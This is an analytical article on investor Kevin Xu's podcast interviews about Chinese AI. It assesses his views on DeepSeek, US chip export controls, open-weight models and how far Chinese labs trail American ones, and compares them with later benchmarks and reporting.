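# Kevin Xu's podcast appearances and interviews on Chinese AI

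## Who Kevin Xu is and where he has spoken about Chinese AI

Kevin Xu is an American technology investor who writes *Interconnected*, a newsletter in English and Chinese on technology, business and geopolitics. He became a regular podcast guest on Chinese AI around January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese lab little known in the West, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones. In these interviews he has estimated how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI, judged whether US restrictions on chip sales are working, and explained why Chinese companies give their models away.

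### Career and financial interests

Xu was born in China, moved to Canada as a child and later to the United States, and holds Canadian and U.S. citizenship. He studied international relations at Brown University, and law and computer science at Stanford. He told host Grace Shao in AI Proem's *Sovereign AI, Open Source, and the Gulf’s Big Bet* that his first job out of college was on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. He followed the campaign team to Washington and worked at the Commerce Department and the White House, mostly in press and communications. Commerce administers export controls, but Xu worked there years before it wrote the chip rules he now discusses.

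He then moved to technology companies. Xu's newsletter "About" page lists PingCAP, a database company with Chinese founders; OSS Capital, which invests in open-source startups; and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. He joined GitHub in 2021 and led its strategy for international expansion. These jobs gave him first-hand knowledge of open-source software and the Chinese programmers who use and write it. He lists no jobs at AI laboratories and says he is not an expert on military questions.

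The newsletter dates from about 2020. Xu told Shao that he writes to test his ideas on readers, and that about half of the ideas turn out to be bad. He had not planned to specialise in China. He also wrote about software, hardware and open source, but readers were most interested in the pieces on the US and China.

Xu also runs Interconnected Capital, a fund that invests in what he calls the "picks and shovels" of AI, the hardware and software that AI companies have to buy, so he has a direct financial interest in the sector he talks about. In the fund's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), he listed its positions on 30 June 2026, which included shares in Intel, Applied Materials (machines for making chips), Ciena (optical networking) and Nebius (computing power for rent). The fund also held put options, which gain value when a share falls, on Arm and Applied Materials. By his account, the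 fund had effectively doubled in the third quarter of 2025, and the second quarter of 2026 was comparable.

Policies Xu has discussed affect some of these companies. Applied Materials sells the kind of equipment that export controls cover. In December 2024 Xu described Intel as a floundering national champion and argued that Washington should think more about building up American industry and less about keeping chips from China, which would benefit Intel's shareholders. The list of holdings dates from eighteen months later, so it doesn't show that he owned Intel at the time. He does not invest in the companies that train models, because he finds that part of the market too confusing, so he avoids the most obvious conflict of interest when he praises or criticises DeepSeek or OpenAI. He still has a weaker one, because cheap, widely used models are good for businesses that sell computing power,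 whichever laboratory trained them, and Xu writes that he will "vocally advocate" for a market with many open models.

### DeepSeek from V3 to the market fall

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the research with the fund's money. In late November 2024, DeepSeek and the e-commerce group Alibaba each showed a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach that autumn with o1.

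On 26 December DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. Its technical report put the training cost at about $5.6 million, the figure that later alarmed investors. DeepSeek's engineers multiplied some 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is roughly what the final training run would have cost somebody who rented the chips. The engineers said it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips and building the data centre, which DeepSeek ran itself. The figure is for V3, not R1, and many people compared it with an American company's total spending on AI, which measures something different. A month later, in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, Xu called the numbers "obviously cherry-picked", but still described the model as very capable and very affordable.

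Xu took an interest in DeepSeek before most commentators did. Xu (2025) wrote about the company for his paying subscribers in *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages* on 3 January, after reading the V3 report. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. On 27 January, American technology shares fell sharply, and Trump mentioned DeepSeek in a speech to Republican members of Congress. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile published by Fidelity, traced the selloff to DeepSeek's free AI assistant, which the company said ran at a fraction of the cost of existing services.

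On ChinaTalk, Xu dismissed theories that DeepSeek had timed R1 to coincide with the inauguration, either to embarrass Washington or to profit from a bet against Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. He argued that anyone who wanted attention in the West would avoid both the day after Christmas and a day when the press wrote only about Trump. He found the Lunar New Year a more plausible deadline, because Chinese companies hurry to finish their work before it, much as American ones do before Christmas. He also thought that the Stargate project, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres announced at the White House just after R1 came out, had helped DeepSeek by making its costs look tiny. Xu was inferring all this from the calendar and claimed no inside knowledge of the company's plans, but his account fits the week of near silence between R1's release and the market's reaction.

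### What the export controls restrict

US export controls on AI limit sales to China of advanced AI chips, the memory used with them, and the machines that make both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad set in October 2022 and tightened it in October 2023. A third round came out on 2 December 2024, the day Xu recorded his *Lawfare Daily* podcast interview, *Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (Frazier, Xu and Patja, 2024). He was still reading the rules, but he singled out the addition of high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Without it, a powerful chip is idle much of the time. The new rules also covered more of the equipment China would need to make such parts itself.

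The export controls are based on the assumption that compute, the processing power used to train and run a model, largely determines how capable the model can be. Xu pointed out that researchers were debating that assumption at the time. The controls also depend on other governments, because some of the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Biden administration officials described their strategy as "small yard, high fence", meaning that they would restrict only a few sensitive technologies, but very tightly. Xu sees the export controls as a tactic that serves this strategy, and he relies on that distinction when he argues that the controls have worked reasonably well.

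### Open weights and open source

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, change and share. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Xu explained why the term fits AI models badly by dividing a model into weights, data and code. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they turn an input into an output. A model the size of V3 has hundreds of billions of them. The data is the text and other material that the model learned from. By code, Xu meant the mathematical functions that make up the model's architecture. In his view, companies had opened only the weights of most models they advertised as open, including Meta's Llama models. He thought the data and the code were "arguably way more important", so he preferred the term "open-weight".

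Xu slightly overstated his case about the code. Nobody can run a model's weights without knowing its architecture, so companies that release weights normally publish the architecture too. They tend to withhold the training code and data. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that a company can withhold both and still call the result open, even though outsiders then cannot reproduce the work or properly check it.

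The weights alone are still very valuable. Scientific American explains that American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can chat with a model but can't download it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, retrain it for a special purpose, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

By Xu's test, R1 is an open-weight model, because DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed paper but not the training data. He does not apply the test consistently when he talks. Eight weeks after setting it out, he described DeepSeek's newest model as "very open-sourced", and by the end of 2025 he was using the terms open-source and open-weight interchangeably. When he speaks of Chinese "open source AI", he nearly always means open weights.

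### The interviews

Xu's first podcast appearances came before ChatGPT and had little to do with AI in today's sense. Jordan Schneider first had him on ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology, for *TikTok, Tesla, Kanye and Open Source*, an episode about a possible TikTok ban and China's plans for technological self-reliance. When Xu returned, Schneider (2021) listed the topics as Tesla's position in China, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and the role of open source in American industrial policy. Software Engineering Daily's *Open Source Industrialization with Kevin Xu* (2021) also covered that last topic.

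The later interviews deal with AI directly, but not all of them have transcripts. Full transcripts exist from *Lawfare Daily*, ChinaTalk's DeepSeek episode and Shao's podcast. High Capacity's newsletter has a transcript of *How China is Riding the Open Source Wave with Kevin Xu*, a conversation with the Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan. Only show notes are available for The Negotiation, a podcast on doing business in Asia, and ChinaTalk's live show *Why it Sucks to Work in AI in China* (2026). Hosts and producers write such notes partly as publicity, so they are reliable for the topics covered but not for what the guest said.

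| Date | Programme and host | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider | TikTok, open source, Chinese self-reliance | Show notes |
| 5 February 2021 | Software Engineering Daily, Jeff Meyerson | Open source and industry | Transcript |
| 11 May 2021 | ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider | Tesla, TSMC, US industrial policy | Show notes |
| 2 December 2024 (published 9 December) | Lawfare Daily, Kevin Frazier | China's AI capacity, new export controls | Automatic transcript |
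| 30 January 2025 | ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider | DeepSeek | Transcript |
| 2025 | The Negotiation, Todd Embley | DeepSeek, Alibaba, chip restrictions | Show notes |
| 30 December 2025 (recorded) | AI Proem, Grace Shao | US-China relations in AI, national AI strategies | Automatic transcript |
| 10 March 2026 | High Capacity, Kyle Chan | History of Chinese open source | Transcript |
| 12 March 2026 | ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider | Working conditions in Chinese AI, open source | Show notes |

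In December 2024 Xu spoke of an "AI race" without much hesitation, but a year later he told AI Proem that the phrase was intellectually lazy and that he had been guilty of using it himself. He argued that a race has a finish line and one winner, whereas even the firmest believers in human-level AI do not think development would stop on reaching it. He proposed "co-opetition" instead, a mixture of competition, cooperation and co-opting, meaning building on the other side's work. He said that after ChatGPT appeared, nearly every Chinese laboratory used Meta's Llama as a building block, and by 2025 American companies such as Airbnb were relying on Alibaba's Qwen models. This borrowing does not show that the two governments see their relations in the same way, and Xu himself contrasted the pragmatism of engineers with the pull of geopolitics.

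Since March 2026 he has continued to comment in writing, in Interconnected and in an op-ed against banning open models that he wrote with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

### How people have received him

There is little evidence of how listeners judge Xu, and most of it comes from people who had invited him. ChinaTalk promoted the DeepSeek interview with the line "if you only read one thing, read this interview". On the website of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Schneider wrote that the two of them "knock it out of the park", but he was advertising his own show. Lawfare had also carried Xu's ChinaTalk appearances in 2020 and 2021, so its decision to carry this episode is a modest endorsement at most. In the transcript in *How China is riding the open source wave* (Chan, 2026), Chan opens his podcast by calling *Interconnected* "one of my very favorite Substacks", and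 Xu immediately returns the compliment.

Repeat invitations probably count for more. Schneider has had Xu on ChinaTalk at least four times, and Xu was also a returning guest on Embley's 2025 episode. Xu's "About" page links to seven items in the *New York Times*, six each in the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and five from Bloomberg. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, mentions three of those papers in its short biography of him. However, Xu's list mixes articles that cite him with articles he wrote. Some of the praise he reprints beside it dates from 2020, so the page shows a reputation as a commentator on technology and China that predates his work on DeepSeek.

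Xu twice praised Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for testing them with the government's nuclear experts, but he misdescribed the agency both times. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that it was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which deals with weapons, not the regulator of civilian reactors. In June 2026, Xu and Lambert offered their op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* to newspapers and magazines. When they published it, they reported that every outlet they approached had turned it down.

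## How far behind Chinese AI is, and whether DeepSeek is typical

In his December 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Xu estimated that China was "a year to maybe a year and a half" behind the best American models. He called this a personal estimate, did not explain how he had reached it, and said the gap kept shifting. He thought that before ChatGPT, the two countries were almost level in older kinds of machine learning, which Chinese companies used in online shopping, finance and manufacturing. ChatGPT took Chinese technologists by surprise. Private and state-backed investors then funded so many new models that people spoke of a "Hundred Model War".

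The estimate fits badly with his remark that day that DeepSeek and Alibaba had just come close to matching OpenAI's o1. That model was less than three months old, so at least two Chinese companies were well under a year behind in reasoning models. R1 came out seven weeks later. By the end of January, Xu was telling ChinaTalk that AI labs were "maybe six months, nine months ahead of each other". This gap is about half as long as his earlier estimate, though he didn't mention that estimate and was talking about labs in general, not the two countries.

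### Measurements of the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index and gives China's lag in months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also gave a lag in months when it tested DeepSeek V4 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Stanford's AI Index compares the best models' scores and gives the difference in per cent (summarised in Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence does the same, and its figures appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

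| Period | Who measured it | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (shortest 4, longest 14) |
| February 2025 | Stanford, in Business Today | None: R1 briefly level with the best US model |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI, in Digital Watch | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | 6% |
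| After DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 3% |

Xu's upper estimate of eighteen months is longer than any lag Epoch has recorded, and his lower estimate is well above Epoch's average. He underrated Chinese AI, though less than some Chinese insiders did. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterward.

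The gap looks smaller when measured in percentages than in months. When the best models on both sides approach full marks on a test, their scores converge even if one side could do much harder work. That may be why Stanford called the gap "effectively closed" a month before CAISI found an eight-month lag.

### Kimi K3

The best argument that China has caught up is Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. In a ranking based on people's preferences in web-interface code, K3 scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Flanders-China reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Ryan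 Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The release dates seem to support that conclusion. K3 appeared seven days after Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, as the blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

K3 did much worse on harder material. It solved only about 39% of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, a score The Decoder described as far behind the best Western models. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six, and suspected that benchmarks overstated its abilities.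 His estimate is more convincing than Fedasiuk's because K3 trailed most on the tests that best distinguish strong models.

Each month of lag also means a larger gap in capability than it did in 2024. Scaling01 points out that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, saying that China is fewer months behind than before but that more progress now happens in each month.

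The autumn's news was mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to its record low after DeepSeek's September release. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) described delays to flagship models, including GLM-5.5 from Z.ai, the Beijing start-up formerly called Zhipu. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months, which would still be shorter than Xu's original estimate.

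### Copying

Frazier had also asked Xu whether Chinese labs were simply stealing Meta's Llama. Xu called this a "half myth". He said Chinese companies did take each new version of Llama apart as soon as it came out, but this wasn't stealing because Meta had published it for anyone to build on. As further evidence against the charge, he said two Chinese companies had nearly matched OpenAI's o1 even though it was closed.

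His point about Llama is sound, but the argument from o1 is weaker, because competitors can collect a closed model's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (2026) reports that Beijing called such claims "groundless". Reuters journalists later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied o1 in 2024, but it does make matching a closed model poor evidence of independence. Borrowing also goes the other way.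 O'Brien notes that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a leading product on Moonshot's K2.5.

### Why Xu thought DeepSeek was an exception

Xu thought DeepSeek was too unusual a company to show what Chinese AI in general could do, though many people took it as proof after R1. His first reason was its funding. Liang Wenfeng could not interest venture capitalists in open-ended research, so his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it. DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors waiting for revenue and, Xu guessed, no sales team. At other labs, he wrote, the sales side wants chips to serve customers while the researchers want the same chips for experiments. Xu listed Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot among the labs under that pressure.

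High-Flyer also supplied the hardware. It had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its trading models before export controls began, and it ran its own data centre, as funds that trade by algorithm tend to do. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on data centres run by Microsoft and Amazon. Xu acknowledged that renting saves a lab a lot of work, but he thought engineers who run their own machines learn how to get more out of them.

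Xu found his evidence in the V3 paper. DeepSeek's engineers stored many numbers in eight bits instead of 16 or 32, which saves memory but loses some precision. They also wrote software to manage the traffic between 2,048 chips, so the chips spent less time waiting for one another's results. Xu thought this skill came from the other two advantages, the engineers' freedom to experiment and their full control of the machines. On ChinaTalk he added that a lab with nothing to sell can publish as much as it likes.

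In the same interview, Xu said DeepSeek hired young people who had no reputations to protect, let them try ideas that might fail, and gave them chips almost immediately, while researchers elsewhere might wait two weeks. Xu was judging from outside the company, and his sources included Liang's rare interviews, which he noted were also recruitment pitches.

Schneider brought up the chip industry, where China has done the opposite and hired veterans. Xu explained the difference using SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC wanted to do what TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea could already do, so it recruited Liang Mong-song, an engineer who had worked for both. One or two such people can show a company how to reach a known result. Nobody knows how to build human-level AI, so in Xu's view experience matters much less there.

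Schneider thought DeepSeek looked like OpenAI before ChatGPT. Both had a young chief executive with a distant goal and no clear plan to make money; Sam Altman had said as much about OpenAI in 2019. Both were also small, with about 150 people at OpenAI in 2020 and about 150 engineers at DeepSeek, and both paid exceptional young recruits very well. Xu had assumed that bigger companies paid more and that DeepSeek attracted people with freedom and open-source pride. Schneider replied that, according to press reports, DeepSeek paid the most, which is easier when the recruits are 25. The comparison suggests that DeepSeek is rare but not unique, and that it might also end up needing a rich partner, as OpenAI did.

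### How much of the argument survives

Alibaba weakened the argument from the start, because it is a huge listed company whose AI team has to justify its costs, yet by Xu's own account it had come close to o1 in the same week as DeepSeek. Moonshot weakens it more, because Xu had named it as a lab under commercial pressure. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and saw "growing depth" across the country's AI companies. Moonshot released K3 eight months later. China Daily reported that by October 2026 Artificial Analysis was rating some models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai above DeepSeek's.

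Job advertisements help to show which of DeepSeek's traits were unusual. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared six Chinese companies with leading American labs. The Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average and the American ones for 5.5. The gap narrows to 3.4 against 5.5 if one counts only advertisements that state a figure. Hiring young people is therefore common in Chinese AI. Moonshot and MiniMax were also recruiting for data centres of their own, so the advantage of having them was spreading too. DeepSeek still stood out for its lack of interest in selling, since only one of its 47 advertisements was for a sales job.

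Xu was right that DeepSeek was an odd company, and his account of how it became so efficient is plausible. But he also wrote that its achievement might be hard to repeat elsewhere, and within eighteen months companies with salespeople, investors and rented chips had come as close to the frontier. His own comparison with SMIC suggests that this was partly because DeepSeek had published its methods, so other Chinese labs could work towards a known result. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China still needed more breakthroughs of its own, as opposed to improvements on existing approaches. If Tang is right, freedom from commercial pressure may matter more for finding new methods than for catching up.

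### DeepSeek's structure since 2025

In January 2025 Xu gave DeepSeek "a good chance" of keeping its structure for at least another year or two. The structure lasted about seventeen more months, until DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026, worth around 50 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, which kept him in charge, and told investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent.

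A much bigger change came in November. An investment vehicle for the second round now holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That stake is worth roughly 106 billion yuan, which matches earlier reports of the amount raised. The backers include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and several of the venture firms that, in Xu's account, had no interest in idealistic research in 2025. Yicai Global expects attention to turn to commercial results. Liang still runs the lab, but the first step of Xu's argument, that nobody is waiting for revenue, is no longer true.

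Xu had thought that looser export controls might upset the arrangement, because DeepSeek would then need money to buy Nvidia chips. But the second round came as American restrictions were tightening. Schneider was more accurate. He had argued that China had plenty of computing power whatever Washington did, and that a large technology company would eventually make Liang an offer.

Both men also expected competitors to try to hire DeepSeek's staff. Xu had heard that the phone and car maker Xiaomi had just hired a key author of the V3 paper to lead its AI division, and he told listeners to watch the company. China Daily reported that in October 2026 two Xiaomi models were among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. One recruit can't explain that result, but few people were discussing Xiaomi as an AI developer when Xu mentioned it.

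### Money and working conditions at Chinese labs

Unlike DeepSeek, most Chinese start-ups never had a hedge fund behind them. When Xu spoke to AI Proem in December 2025, Zhipu and MiniMax were about to list their shares in Hong Kong. Each had revenue in the tens of millions of dollars and losses in the hundreds of millions. Xu compared their revenue with OpenAI's, which was about $20 billion annualised. He thought the two companies were going public early because the venture capital that would once have kept them private had dried up. He wanted to see a path to operating profit before investing.

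But he got MiniMax's business wrong. He said most of its revenue came from selling other businesses access to its models, and that it and Zhipu both seemed limited to the Chinese market. Wu and colleagues found that about 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products, such as a companion app, and that 73% of its 2025 revenue came from abroad. His description fits Zhipu, which earned under 10% of its revenue abroad and mostly ran models on customers' own machines. Investors have not shared his caution. By June 2026, Zhipu was worth $95 billion on the stock market and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang.

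Xu used the same revenue figures to challenge the common belief that China is putting AI to use faster than the United States. He told AI Proem that AI is more visible in Chinese streets and factories, but that American labs earn vastly more from it, and that higher American prices explain only part of the difference. He added that Chinese cities hold back permits for driverless taxis to protect drivers' jobs, though he said this was not exactly public knowledge and gave no source. His figures show that China's AI industry is small, but revenue is a poor measure of how much a country uses AI or benefits from it, because it leaves out what customers gain. A factory that runs a free Chinese model, for example, adds nothing to any lab's sales.

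In March 2026 he and Schneider discussed why working in Chinese AI looks harder than working in the West. ChinaTalk's show notes list less computing power, smaller potential rewards, more political constraints and a much weaker market for business software. They also discussed upheaval in Alibaba's Qwen team as a sign of the limits of Chinese labs, and shopping as a field where Chinese companies might still beat Western ones. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's later valuations weaken the point about rewards, at least for founders and employees who own shares, but not the point about business software.

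### Whether it is a race

By the end of 2025 Xu had stopped calling AI development a race, because he thought it had no finish line. He told AI Proem that his own word, "co-opetition", was awkward and that he didn't expect it to catch on.

It hasn't caught on in Washington. The day after K3's release, David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks wants light regulation, and talk of a race helps his case. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a more substantial argument, which Xu and Schneider discussed on ChinaTalk. He fears that if China reaches human-level AI before the democracies do, it will use the technology militarily.

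That argument requires only a period in which one side is far enough ahead to gain an advantage that the other can't undo, not a finish line. The faster models improve, the more a lead of a few months could matter. Xu answered Amodei by separating the uses of AI. He accepted that military uses are a matter of conflict, but said that nobody would care which country's AI found a cure for cancer. These uses are hard to separate because the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital, a business and an army. Xu doubted that current models made weapons much more harmful and found cyberattacks a more plausible danger.

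## Whether US export controls have worked

On 2 December 2024, a few hours after the third round of chip rules was released, Xu told Frazier and colleagues that the controls had been tough enough to keep China "reasonably behind". He didn't specify whether he meant months or model versions, and said the American lead might sometimes be uncomfortable. He thought nobody should have expected China to "lie down flat and give up". This is a low standard for success, because the controls meet it as long as American labs stay ahead.

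He attached two conditions. The first was that the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most language models since, turns out to be the route to human-level AI. A design that needed far less computing power would make a chip shortage matter less. The second was that Japan and the Netherlands go along with the controls. Xu thought this alliance was already "falling apart a little bit". ASML and Tokyo Electron want steady access to a huge market, and Washington had not persuaded their governments that the rules made Europe or Japan safer. He expected those governments to withhold cooperation as leverage in tariff talks with Trump.

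The first condition has held so far, at least in that more compute still produces better models. The second has held only in part. In November 2026 senators were still promoting bills to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the Western system for keeping technology from the Soviet bloc, supports Xu's worry. It found that control regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect.

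Xu told ChinaTalk that the export controls had worked "reasonably well". He said that without them Chinese labs would have got much further than DeepSeek and Alibaba had, but offered no measurement to support this. Many commentators took the release of R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

### Strategy and tactic

Xu thought the people who were "hyperventilating" about failure had confused strategy with tactics. He treated "small yard, high fence" as the strategy, or why the United States restricts technology, and export controls as the tactic, or how it does so. A tactic can work even if the strategy is a mistake, and a new strategy would change the controls however well they were working. The distinction is useful, but "small yard, high fence" is a poor example of a "why" because it mostly describes how much to restrict and how tightly. The aim behind it is to stay ahead of China.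 The Asia Society similarly advises that export controls "should be a tool, not the strategy".

In January 2025 Xu said the big unknown was whether Trump would change the strategy. Washington has since banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then lifted the ban in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips, but according to IFP, a think tank, it was 20% ahead of the banned H100 at inference, which means running a model that has already been trained.

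After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Deliveries were still negligible in July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the US limit for each company at 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

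That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting. The Associated Press reported that data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had criticised "mixed signals" in February, when the government was reopening H200 sales while Congress wanted to restrict cloud access. Xu was right that the strategy was the thing to watch. In August 2025 he published a post titled "P(Grand Bargain) = 55%", about the odds of a deal between the US and Chinese governments.

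### Amodei, Schneider and Lutnick

Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay called for much tighter controls. Schneider said on ChinaTalk that Amodei believes AI is about to become enormously powerful and wants to cut China off from chips like the H100 so that liberal democracies, not the Chinese Communist Party, decide how that happens. Schneider largely agreed. He thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would soon bring a dramatic military advantage, which was enough for him to take the controls "really seriously", though he regretted the social cost of limiting who can work on the technology.

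He was much less satisfied than Xu with the rules themselves. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), published the day after Xu spoke to Frazier, suggested that Chinese stockpiling might already have made the new measures partly obsolete. The two men differ partly over timing. Anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years needs the American lead to be large when it arrives, so "reasonably behind" isn't much comfort. Over a longer period, it matters more whether the controls help China build its own chip industry.

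Howard Lutnick took a harder line at his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary. He said that DeepSeek's people "stole things, they broke in", and complained that they relied on Meta's open models and had found ways around the rules on Nvidia chips. He wanted to back the controls with tariffs. In the clip that Schneider played, Lutnick gave no evidence of a break-in, and using a free model is lawful. His claim that DeepSeek evaded the chip rules is the most plausible of the three. Schneider took the testimony as an early sign that Trump would not trade the controls away. The H200 decision, which followed a summit, and Lutnick's own record both count against that reading. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might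 have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

### Military uses

Xu had argued for separating the uses of AI before he answered Amodei. In December 2024 he told Frazier and colleagues that drones, the usual example of AI in war, were well under way before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about language models. He pointed out that Biden and Xi had recently agreed to keep a human in the loop for any nuclear launch. He thought much of the remaining military use was office work, since an army can use a language model to run its procurement and supply chains, as any large company would. On ChinaTalk he added that the benefit people mention most when the Pentagon uses Palantir software is better supply-chain management. He treated business productivity and medicine as separate categories.

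Xu's description of how armies were using language models in early 2025 is fair, but less reassuring than he made it sound. Armies can win or lose wars because of supply, so better logistics is a military gain even if the software is ordinary. Schneider was also worried about later systems, which might speed up research into things like laser weapons or underwater radar.

Chip controls can't follow Xu's categories, since chips are as general-purpose as models. Schneider conceded that it was probably impossible to stop the Chinese army from benefiting, since it would have first access to whatever chips there were. If so, a shortage hurts Chinese hospitals and businesses before it hurts the army, and the military case for the controls depends on Amodei's claim that the total amount of compute decides who reaches the most powerful systems first.

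### What DeepSeek could have built with more chips

Xu's verdict depends on what DeepSeek would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. R1 by itself is weak evidence either way. High-Flyer's A100s predate the controls, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, cut-down chips that Nvidia designed for China under the 2022 rules and could sell there until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the early rules came late and had gaps, but it is little evidence of how well the tighter ones work.

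Liang's complaints are more direct evidence. In January 2025 he met Premier Li Qiang. According to what Xu called the most reliable leak from the meeting, Liang said that DeepSeek needed more chips and that export controls really hurt. He had an obvious motive to say this, since Li might be able to get him more chips. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) cites a Chinese report in which Liang also named high-end chips, not cash, as the main problem. A shortage is compatible with Xu's remark that DeepSeek's researchers got chips almost immediately, because a small team might have plenty for its experiments but far too few for a much larger model.

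Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it had. The same Chinese report put the number at more than 10,000 A100s but quoted the AI consultant Dylan Patel, who thought it was closer to 50,000. If Patel was right, DeepSeek was less short of chips than it looked, and the controls either came too late or failed to stop chips from getting through. The lower figure would make its models more impressive and mean that the controls constrained it more. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, but that doesn't show how many DeepSeek had because it leaves out earlier experiments.

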